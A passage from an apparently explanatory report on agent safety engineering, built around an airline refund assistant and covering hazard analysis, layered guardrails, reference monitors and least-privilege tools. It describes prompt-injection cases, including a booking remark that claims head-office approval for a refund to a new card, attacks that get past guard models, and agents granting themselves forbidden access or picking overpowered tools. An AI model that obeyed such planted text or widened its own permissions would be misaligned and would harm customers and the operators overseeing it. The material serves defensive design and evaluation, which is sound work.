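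They sort risks by where they arise (tools, model, memory or the system as a whole) and by impact. They rate choosing the wrong tool as low impact, poisoned memory as medium and a dangerous chain of tool calls as high. These ratings are a starting point at best, because impact depends on what the tools can do. For example, they rate wrong values in a tool call as low impact, but at the airline one wrong digit can expose a stranger's itinerary.

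Ghosh and colleagues study how weaknesses combine by treating the agent as a network and inserting attacks at chosen points. If a tester hides an instruction in one of many documents and nothing happens, the model may have resisted it, or the search may never have retrieved the document. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by adding the malicious text directly to the search results and measuring its effect at each later stage.

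They tried this on Nvidia's AI-Q research assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarises the results, refines the summary and writes a report. They tested 22 attack scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for 2,310 runs. Scores ranged from 0 for a failed attack to 1 for a fully successful one. At least one attack succeeded in all but three scenarios.

| Source of the attack | Mean score after first summary | Mean score in final report |
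|---|---|---|
| The user's own request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Text in search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The later stages removed more than half the effect of malicious search results but none of the effect of malicious users. A control diagram could not have predicted those numbers. However, the two groups of attacks also had different goals. Many of the user attacks asked for a harmful report, while many of the search attacks tried to insert something irrelevant, which a refining stage would tend to cut. A language model also did much of the scoring, and it matched human scores exactly in 77% of a sample of 99.

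The scores measure what happens once malicious text has reached the model. They leave out how often such text would get there and how much damage it would do, so they are not probabilities of harm.

Ghosh and colleagues tested only deliberate attacks, on an assistant whose tools could read but not change anything. Their tests would miss the airline's double refund, which can happen without an attacker, and the missing feedback about the old fare page, which is a problem between teams. STPA can find both, but it doesn't estimate how often a model will follow a planted instruction. It also can't find hazards in parts of the system that the analysts left out of the diagram.

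The airline could combine the methods by using the table of unsafe control actions to choose its tests. For the unconfirmed refund, testers would plant an instruction in a booking's remarks and record whether a refund request reached the tool.

### Deciding where a rule belongs

Some requirements come from laws, standards and company policies rather than from a hazard analysis, and these are usually written in general language. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for translating such norms into controls. These can be built into the system's architecture, run as checks while the system operates, or applied afterwards through audits and other assurance. The method sends unclear or high-impact cases to a person.

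Suppose the airline's policy requires human approval for large refunds. The analyst first rewrites the norm as a control with seven parts, written κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩:

- *a*, who acts: the assistant
- *x*, the type of action: issuing a refund
- *r*, what the control protects: the airline's money
- φ, the condition: the refund is above €1,000
- δ, the decision: hold the refund and ask a member of staff
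- ε, the evidence: a record of who approved it and when
- *o*, the owner: the head of payments

The analyst then applies six criteria to decide whether software can enforce the control at runtime, before the action happens. Comparing the control with a vaguer norm shows how the criteria work.

| Criterion | A runtime check suits the norm if... | "Staff approve refunds above €1,000" | "Treat bereaved customers fairly" |
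|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Someone must prevent the harm beforehand | Yes, the money leaves at once | Partly, since patterns appear only over many cases |
| Observability | Software can see the relevant facts in advance | Yes, the request contains the amount | No, much of the context is missing |
| Clarity of the rule | The rule is exact | Yes, it is a number | No |
| Judgment | The decision needs little of it | Yes, for the threshold | No |
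| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Yes, the customer may have spent the money | Partly, since staff can reopen a refusal |
| Evidence | A log can show clearly what happened | Yes | Only in part |

A runtime check should enforce the approval norm, but other safeguards are needed too. The architecture must give the assistant no other route to the payment service. The person approving the refund needs to see the fare rule and the customer's documents. Auditors can later look for refunds just under the limit.

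Those audits might reveal that two refunds of €600 on one booking would both pass, although the airline presumably meant to catch them. The condition should therefore cover the total refunded on a booking. Koch recommends checking whether translated rules keep the norm's original meaning and whether they cover sequences of actions as well as single actions.

The fairness norm mostly belongs in the design of the refund conditions, in human review of unusual cases and in regular audits. Koch similarly concludes that a runtime check suits a purchasing agent's €5,000 approval limit but not a requirement to rank suppliers fairly.

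Koch has proposed this method but not tested it on a deployed agent, and two analysts could easily disagree about how much judgment a norm requires. It still prevents the common mistake of writing a vague principle into a runtime filter and considering it enforced. It works best alongside hazard analysis because a refund policy, for example, is unlikely to cover retries after a late confirmation.

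### Reusing known designs

Once a team knows its requirements, it can use design patterns, which are solutions that others have already worked out. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) collects 14 patterns from a literature review. For each pattern, it describes the problem it addresses, how it works, and its benefits and drawbacks.

The "AI mode switcher" lets people turn an AI component on or off, override its decisions or return the system to an earlier state. At the airline, staff could disable the refund tool during an attack while the assistant kept answering questions. Returning to an earlier state can reverse a booking but not a refund that has reached a customer's bank account, so the airline might hold large refunds for a day.

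The "continuous ethical validator" checks a running system's results against its requirements and alerts the team when the system breaches one. For example, it could compare refund decisions across languages every week. Lu and colleagues say a drawback is that it has limited use for some ethical risks, which was also the difficulty with the fairness norm.

The "ethical black box" is a log that nobody can alter, much like the recorder in the group's later reference architecture. Lu and colleagues list privacy as its drawback. The airline's log would contain details of deaths in customers' families, so a pattern that meets the accountability requirement creates a new privacy hazard. The listed drawbacks are the most useful feature of the collection, because they show a team which hazards to add to its analysis. A team can't determine from the collection which patterns its own system needs.

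### Do these methods find more than a checklist?

Checklists and question banks use the same prepared questions for every system. They are quick, but they cover only problems their writers thought of. STPA should be better at finding problems caused by unusual interactions, because analysts generate the questions from a diagram of the actual system. The available experiments test this only indirectly, because they compare STPA with other engineering methods rather than with checklists or question banks.

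In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also used fault tree analysis, which works back from one accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which identifies how each component or step could fail.

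| Method | Average share of all reported safety requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but also took the longest. Per minute of work, it produced only about 10% more requirements than FMEA. The students worked in three groups that each handed in one joint list per task, so each average comes from three lists. The shares are also based on what the students reported, with no known set of real hazards for comparison.

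Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied STPA and FMEA to the same image generator. The two methods found similar numbers of problems, including 22 each in preparing the training data, but the kinds of problems differed. Both revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words used by particular social groups, but only STPA revealed that the team responsible for safety might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. The same person led them all, so what she learned from one method may have helped her with the other.

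These results support using STPA for timing and communication problems, which are common in agents that depend on several tools and teams. Neither experiment included a checklist or an agent. In a direct test, one team would analyse an agent with a checklist and another would analyse the same agent with STPA. The risks each team found would then be compared with the incidents that followed.

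## How much protection do layers of guardrails give?

Any single check on an AI system will miss something, so engineers usually combine several. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. A nuclear plant, for example, needs reliable equipment, but it also has monitoring and emergency plans in case that equipment fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs the same approach because no single technique makes it safe enough.

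How much extra layers help depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Three guardrails that each miss one attack in ten might let through one in a thousand if their misses are unrelated, or one in ten if they all miss the same attacks. Researchers have only recently begun to measure where real guardrails fall between these extremes.

### What guardrails can check and do

The Data61 group that designed the reference architecture for agents has also classified the guardrails that agents can use. In *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2024) borrow an image from risk management to describe each guardrail as a slice of cheese with holes. Harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

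One taxonomy sorts guardrails by what they check, which can be a stage of the work (the prompt, an intermediate result or the final result) or a part of the agent, such as its goals, plans, memory, tools or documents. It also lists 13 things a guardrail can do. A guardrail can block, filter, flag, modify or validate something, or ask a person to review it. It can also fall back to the previous step when a step fails, retry, make several calls in parallel, defer a request, isolate a component, keep a backup or evaluate a result.

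Some of these combinations would look like this at the airline:

| What the guardrail checks | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Filter | Remove card numbers but keep the 13-digit ticket number |
| Memory | Flag | Mark a note about fare conditions as belonging to an earlier trip |
| Documents | Filter | Drop expired fare pages from the search results |
| Plan | Validate | Check that the plan cancels the seat before requesting the refund |
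| Tool call | Defer | Hold a second refund request until the first payment's status is known |
| Final reply | Modify | Replace a wrong deadline with the one in the current fare rules |

Shamsujjoha and colleagues also list 14 qualities that guardrails need. Seven are qualities that guardrails should secure in the agent: accuracy, efficiency, privacy, security, safety, fairness and compliance. The other seven are qualities of the guardrail itself, which should work in new situations, suit different users, adapt to new threats, leave a record, move easily between agents, work with other software and make its decisions understandable. These qualities can conflict. For example, a filter that updates itself to catch customers' new insults adapts well, but staff may struggle to explain later why it blocked a particular message.

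The taxonomy is a useful list of places to put checks, but it is much weaker evidence that the checks work. It rests on 32 studies, mostly from a literature search in March 2024, and Shamsujjoha and colleagues did not validate the architecture in operation. They assume that different layers miss different failures. A team also has to know its hazards before it picks an action. For example, the taxonomy lists retrying as an action for tools, but retrying a refund after a late confirmation can make the airline pay twice.

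### How the main kinds work

The simplest guardrails are classifiers, which sort inputs or outputs into categories such as safe and unsafe. Some, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are guard models, which judge whether content or an action is acceptable. A developer can give Llama Guard a new list of categories in its instructions, as *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) explains. The airline could add a category for replies that promise compensation. A content classifier is much less useful for checking actions, because a request to refund a fraudster's card contains no offensive or dangerous words.

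Programmable dialogue rules control the course of a conversation. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes an open-source toolkit from Nvidia that sits between the user and the model. Developers write the permitted conversations in a language called Colang, and the toolkit handles each message in three steps:

1. A model matches the message to a known intention, such as asking for a refund.
2. The toolkit finds the most similar written conversations and gives them to a model as examples. The model chooses the next step, such as asking for the ticket number.
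3. The toolkit carries out that step and, if necessary, has a model write the reply.

The written rules are fixed, but a model still has to match each message to them. If a customer writes that her father has died and she can't fly on Friday, the model may choose a message of condolence and never start the refund conversation.

Other guard models judge what an agent does. GuardAgent, an early example, uses a language model to check an agent's actions against written rules. The developer supplies the rules, a description of the agent, and a log of the user's request and the agent's proposed action. The model writes a plan for checking the action, turns the plan into a short program, and runs it. If the program finds a violation, GuardAgent denies the action.

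Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested their guardrail, GuardAgent, on a hospital agent, where each type of staff may see only certain databases, and on a web agent with rules such as no car rental without a driving licence. With each of four underlying models, GuardAgent judged more than 98% of the hospital requests and more than 83% of the web actions correctly. Llama Guard scored about 50% on both, no better than chance.

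The GuardAgent paper also tested a model that was given the same rules and judged requests directly, without writing code. In one case, a nurse's question required the diagnosis database, which nurses may not open. The model added that database to the nurse's permitted list and approved the request. GuardAgent's program compared the required databases with the permitted ones and refused the request. GuardAgent can still translate rules into code incorrectly. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, it allowed 20 of the 100 forbidden web actions, mainly in cases involving a broad rule about films, music and videos.

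*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents guard models that read a whole run, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name, guesses that the user means a colleague, and reports that it has sent the money. The final message looks harmless, so a guard can detect the problem only if its input includes the three contacts and the guess.

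The laboratory trained AgentDoG on synthetic runs. For each run, it chose a source of risk, a type of failure and a type of harm, and had models write a matching run with tool calls. It generated more than 100,000 runs and discarded about half, for instance because a tool call was malformed or the run did not match its labels.

It then tested the guards on 500 runs with tools that did not appear in the training data. The best version caught 95.6% of the unsafe runs and judged 92.8% of all runs correctly. The underlying model scored 61.6% before this training. Llama Guard 3 caught 6.8% of the unsafe runs. The same method produced the training and test runs, which probably helped AgentDoG. However, the same version scored 91.8% and 80.4% on two tests from other groups.

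AgentDoG is less reliable at diagnosing unsafe runs. A version trained to do this correctly identified the source of the risk in 82% of them but the type of failure in only 32%. The tests also used complete runs, whereas a guard meant to stop a refund has to judge an unfinished run before the tool call. The successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), still judges the full run, but its developers added written reasons to the training data and designed it for cheaper deployment.

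### The arithmetic of adding layers

Suppose the airline has three guardrails that each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose half of each guardrail's misses come from one shared weakness, such as failing to recognise instructions in a rare language. Then 5% of all attacks exploit that weakness and pass every layer. Each guardrail also misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks, but only about 0.01% of all attacks get through all three this way. In total, about 5% of attacks get through, 50 times as many as before.

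A fourth guardrail that was just as accurate but had the same weakness would leave the share of attacks that get through at about 5%. A much less accurate one that missed half of all attacks, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 2.5%. A guardrail's accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how much protection it adds.

For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula:

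P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1.

Adding layers usually increases false alarms, because a legitimate request has to pass every layer. Three independent guardrails that each wrongly stop 2% of legitimate requests let through 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 94.1% of them and stop about 5.9%. Out of 10,000 legitimate customer requests a month, they would stop about 588, compared with 200 for a single layer. Overlap between the guardrails lowers that number, and if all three stopped the same requests, the total would stay at 200.

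### Do real guardrails miss the same things?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether miss rates multiply for guardrails that check agents' actions. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block. One of the five layers was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
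|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' misses had a correlation of about 0.43. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection. The conversion divides the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. For these two judges, that is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Other pairs of judges equalled between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, while the patterns combined with one judge equalled between 1.8 and 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

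It is unclear why the judges miss so many of the same actions. Some actions are hard for any judge to assess, which explained 32% to 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on the method of calculation. The rest might come from similar training, but Yang's data can't show that.

The tests also confirmed that improving one layer may not improve the system. Extra patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but added nothing to any group of three judges, because the judges already caught the same actions.

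Yang's results probably overstate how much protection mixed layers give. The project that built the pattern layer also supplied the test actions, and had added rules after seeing some of them. On another team's dataset, where every layer missed most cases, patterns and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. No attacker adapted to the guardrails in any of these tests.

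Results also depend on whether the team counts a referral to a person as a catch. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions with referrals counted as catches and 9.8% without. The airline should count them only if someone is available to review them before the refund goes out.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two older open models and attacked them with 100 harmful requests, adapting the attack to the safeguard wherever possible. On the main model, Vicuna-7B, attacks succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard. A guard model reduced this to 3% and one other safeguard reduced it to 65%. The other five made no measurable difference, so a team using all seven would mostly have been relying on the guard model. However, a second type of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

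One of the ineffective safeguards used the model's internal activations to detect harmful prompts. In an ordinary test, it separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack moved the scores it gave them into the range for harmless ones.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that safeguards' failures overlapped, but could not trace the overlap to particular pairs of safeguards. The overlap was no clearer than the agreement between two separate attacks on the unprotected model. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence.

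Models' errors may overlap more in the future. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. It focuses on companies that use similar models to write, guard and test their software, because the models in all three roles could have the same blind spot. Ordinary software has a similar problem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification often failed on the same inputs. A recent repeat of the experiment, with 48 programs written by coding agents using 23 models, also found substantial shared failures.

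### Guardrails that predict consequences

Some guardrails use a model to predict the consequences of a proposed action, then warn the agent or block the action. This could help when harm comes later, such as when an agent cancels a seat and the refund then fails. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach with four models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks.

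The experiment had three settings. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the advisory setting, it could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the blocking setting, the guardrail checked eligible actions before they ran, and the agent had to revise any rejected actions. Each cell below gives the scores out of 100 for no forecasts, advisory and blocking, in that order.

| Model | Safety, digital workflows | Task completion, digital workflows | Tasks completed safely, household |
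|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

On the digital workflows, blocking raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points, while advisory forecasts lowered the scores of two. Blocking also reduced task completion by 8 points for GLM and 5 for GPT. In the household tasks, blocking helped Gemini considerably and made GLM worse.

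Small differences in the household column probably mean little. GPT never requested a forecast there in the advisory setting, yet it scored 5.5 points lower than it did without forecasts. Since no forecast could have caused the drop, it was due either to chance or to having the forecasting tool available.

One of the two explanations Zhao and colleagues give for the mixed results is that the forecasts were unreliable, especially for risks several actions ahead. Some of the seven forecasting models they tested had high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. Most actions are harmless, so a model can reach high accuracy by usually predicting no risk.

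The other explanation is that agents did not use the forecasts properly. In one run, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish, and did not check further. To study this more systematically, Zhao and colleagues tampered with the forecasts in the blocking setting for Qwen. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they reversed the forecasts, so that safe actions looked dangerous and vice versa, the safety score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7.

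Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from interrupting the agent rather than from good forecasts. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, just as an airline could prevent every wrong refund by paying none. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how much work the agent completed.

Better forecasts alone may not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues also ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and gave the agent the real result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, because the agent could still break a rule at a later step. The study tested guardrails that predict consequences, not content classifiers or guards that judge completed runs.

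### Lost usefulness, false alarms and delay

Other learned guardrails also make agents less useful. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, tested several on an agent safety benchmark. These are averages over four underlying models:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely and helpfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| LlamaFirewall | 46.5% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 44.9% | 43.6% |
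| TS-Guard | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Safiron | 40.7% | 37.2% |

Each guardrail stopped some attacks, but at least 40% still succeeded. The guardrails' effect on useful work varied a lot. Safiron and TS-Guard gave similar protection, but Safiron reduced useful work by about 7 points and TS-Guard by about 1. Xiong and colleagues compared these guardrails with their own method, in which models repeatedly rewrite the software around the agent in response to a description of an attack. That method reduced successful attacks to 35.8% and raised safe and helpful completions to 49.8%, so better protection does not always make an agent less useful.

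A whole system's false alarm rate is hard to predict from tests of its parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards separately and estimated that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%. Many of the harmless prompts closely resembled harmful ones, so ordinary customers would probably see far fewer refusals.

The number of false alarms can also depend on how a team runs a guard model. In one of Yang's data collections, a judge raised false alarms on 6 of 379 acceptable actions. In another, which used the same recorded model version but presented the cases differently, it raised 76.

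When attacks are rare, even an accurate guard can produce mostly false alarms. The results in *AgentDoG* imply that its best version wrongly flagged about 25 of the 250 safe runs, or 10%. Suppose the airline's assistant has 10,000 conversations and 1% are unsafe. At the test's rates, the guard would catch about 96 of the 100 unsafe conversations and flag about 990 safe ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. That share might be lower in practice, because the safe runs in the test were difficult cases in which an agent met a risk and handled it correctly.

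An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. If the airline's output filter wrongly flags mentions of death as dangerous, it might block only 2% of all legitimate requests but most of those from bereaved customers.

Guard models also take time and money. Zhao and colleagues found that blocking with forecasts used 6.3 times as many tokens on digital workflows as running without them, and about 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process, and companies usually pay by the token. If a guard takes half a second per check and checks the input, four tool calls and the reply one after another, the customer waits three seconds longer. The airline could shorten the wait by running the input check while the model drafts its answer, but the check on a refund has to finish before the payment.

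### The case for learned guardrails

Many of the poor results for learned guardrails may come from using the wrong guard. *AgentDoG* suggests that older guard models did badly partly because their developers trained them on short conversations and never on agents' runs. The improvement from 61.6% to 92.8% in the same underlying model supports this. However, a guard that is accurate on its own can still miss the same cases as the other layers.

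They can also point to serious weaknesses in the obvious alternatives. Xiang and colleagues wrote the hospital's access rules into the agent's own instructions. With GPT-4, the agent then handled only 3.2% of the permitted requests correctly. GuardAgent, which ran separately, did not reduce the agent's performance on those requests.

Fixed rules have the opposite weakness to a judge, because they catch only what their writers anticipated. In Yang's tests, 87 dangerous actions came from areas the text patterns covered poorly, such as cloud services. The patterns alone missed 46 of them. Adding one judge reduced the misses to one to three, depending on the judge, or up to seven if referrals to a person count as misses. This is strong evidence for including a learned guardrail, at least when no attacker is adapting to it.

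A second judge can be worth adding even if its errors overlap with the first's. In Yang's tests, adding one cut the miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%, though it would have fallen to 1.1% if the judges' errors had been independent. Whether that justifies the extra false alarms and delay depends on the action. The airline might accept them before issuing a large refund but not before answering a question about baggage.

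For the refund itself, the airline would do better to pair a guard model with software checks on the amount and the payment card than to add a third judge. A persuasive message that fools one judge may fool the others, but it has no effect on the software checks.

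## Which actions can fixed rules block, and which need a person's approval?

The airline's software checks on refunds belong in a reference monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor can allow a requested action, deny it or refer it to a person. Fixed rules suit decisions that depend on facts software can look up, such as an amount or a card number. If a decision needs judgment, the monitor can hold the action until a person decides.

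### How a reference monitor handles a tool call

Suppose the assistant wants to refund €240.

1. The model writes a request with the ticket number, the amount and the card to pay.
2. The monitor receives the request before the refund tool does and checks its format. A request without an amount goes no further.
3. The monitor looks up the relevant facts in systems that the model cannot change. For example, the booking database supplies the ticket's owner and the payment service supplies the original card.
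4. It compares the request and the facts with the rules.
5. If the rules allow the refund, the monitor passes the request to the tool. If they forbid it, the monitor returns an error with the reason, so the agent can try something else. If they require approval, the monitor holds the request until a person answers.
6. It records the request, the rule that decided it and the result.

The monitor looks up the facts itself because the model's account may be wrong. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar design for cloud infrastructure. An agent might send a well-formed command to shut down a server without accounting for a vital database that runs on it, so the software first checks the command against the actual state of the system. In the prototype, this check added a median of 12.4 milliseconds, a delay an airline customer would not notice.

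Checking a request is also much easier than predicting what a program will do. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) bases this point on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will break a given rule. A monitor avoids this problem by waiting until the program makes a request and then checking the few fields in that request. This advantage disappears if the request is itself a program. An assistant that can run any script it writes could hide a payment inside one, and the monitor would receive only a request to run a script.

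### A refund policy for the airline

The monitor reads these rules from the top and stops at the first one that applies:

```
refund(ticket, amount, card)

 1  DENY   if the ticket does not belong to the logged-in customer
 2  DENY   if card is not the card that paid for the ticket
 3  DENY   if the customer has not confirmed this ticket and this amount
 4  DENY   if the booking database does not show the ticket as cancelled
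 5  DENY   if a refund for this ticket is already paid or pending
 6  DENY   if amount is more than the customer paid
 7  ASK    if the fare is non-refundable and the customer
           made a bereavement claim before departure
 8  ASK    if the fare is refundable and total refunds
           on the booking would exceed €1,000
 9  ALLOW  if the fare is refundable
10  DENY   everything else
```

Here are three requests:

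| Request | What the monitor finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A customer cancels a refundable €240 ticket and confirms the refund | No earlier refunds on the booking, and the original card | Allow (rule 9) |
| A remark planted in a booking says that head office has approved a €900 refund to a new card | The card did not pay for the ticket | Deny (rule 2) |
| The bereaved customer asks for €380 back on a non-refundable ticket | She made the claim two days before departure | Ask a member of staff (rule 7) |

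The fraudster could try again with the original card and confirm the refund himself. If his fare is non-refundable and he has made no bereavement claim, rule 10 still blocks the refund. The remark about head office has no effect because the monitor never reads remarks.

The confirmation in rule 3 has to come from a button the customer pressed, because a model might generate a confirmation she never gave. If two identical requests arrive at the same moment, the monitor's check could find no earlier refund for either, so the monitor has to lock the ticket while it checks each one.

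Rule 4 of the policy is also a mistake, because it requires the assistant to cancel the ticket before it requests the refund. If staff then reject the bereavement claim, the customer has already given up a ticket that she might have been able to change. Staff should decide on the claim before the assistant cancels the ticket. The monitor would enforce Rule 4 every time despite this mistake, and McCann warns that enforcing a policy does not show whether it is right.

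### Least privilege and complete mediation in practice

Under least privilege, the assistant's permissions change with its task. To answer a question about baggage, it needs the baggage rules but not the refund tool. To open a booking, it needs access to that customer's bookings but not a password for the whole database.

Few organisations achieve this. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. They also describe a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one project. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can open. An instruction planted in a public project has reportedly led an agent with such access to publish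 the user's private work.

Agents do not reliably limit themselves either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The software that grants permissions therefore has to set the limit.

Complete mediation requires engineers to close every route around the monitor. The guarantees in He and Yu's paper hold only if every change to the system passes through the one component that runs approved requests. At the airline, engineers could list every password and key that can move money and make sure the assistant holds none of them.

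Users can create ways around a check simply for convenience. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users write standing rules that approve certain commands. Some users approve every Python command, although a Python program can do almost anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automatic approval mode suspends such broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Anthropic admits that its list of these rules will always be incomplete.

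### Writing rules for single actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, a check, which states the conditions, and an enforcement, which states what happens next. The airline's limit on large refunds would look roughly like this:

```
rule @large_refund
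trigger refund
check   booking_total_above(1000)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

`user_inspection` pauses the agent until a person decides, and the airline would have its staff make that decision. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider its plan. Reconsidering is the weakest option because it leaves the decision with the model.

A programmer, or a model, still has to write the code behind each check. Adding up refunds takes a few lines, but the main example in *AgentSpec* is harder. A user asks the agent to send 100 dollars to Bob, and the rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. To apply that rule, the software needs a reliable record of which Bob is the user's son.

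Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The rules caught more than 90% of a coding agent's risky programs and made a self-driving system obey traffic rules in every scenario. They also stopped a simulated household robot from doing any of the hazardous tasks, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the researchers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results mainly show that rules work against dangers the rule writers expected. The researchers also judged 58 of the 333 programs that the coding rules flagged to be harmless.

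AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used it with three rules, for deleting files, uploading data and opening system files. None of these rules covers the failures the paper studied, such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its goal.

### Limiting permissions to the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks every tool call that no rule allows. Its rules are about a tool's name and the values in the request, so a rule might allow the agent to send messages, but only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it. When Progent blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user or return an error explaining why.

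The values in the request matter. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that can only remove whole tools. That defence either removed a tool the agent needed or left it available for the attack too.

Nobody can write a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts one from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent finds more information. Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, so the agent needs permission to read them and to post the summary. One of those messages might contain a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model that updates the policy might propose allowing it.

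Progent guards against this by checking whether a policy change expands the agent's permissions. A change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies. Progent applies narrowings automatically and requires approval for expansions, so a planted instruction cannot expand the agent's permissions unnoticed.

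On AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, messaging, travel and office work, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without a loss in useful work. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of the policy automatically in this test, to represent the worst case. The initial policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When people reviewed that policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewers had few updates to decide on.

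Progent does not check the text of an agent's answers, however, and it cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as a product page worded to make the agent prefer one valid purchase over another. When Progent runs as a relay between the agent and outside tools, it is easy to install but misses tools built into the agent.

A bigger problem for the airline is that Progent derives permissions from the user's request on the assumption that the user is honest, and here the user may be the fraudster. The airline therefore has to set the refund policy, which must take priority over any policy derived from the conversation. Progent supports this by letting an organisation write fixed policies that task policies cannot override.

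### Stepping in before a violation

Some harms result from a series of steps that are each harmless on their own. A household robot turns on the stove, then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Neither action breaks a rule, but the robot may not return in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that estimates how likely such a run is to end in harm.

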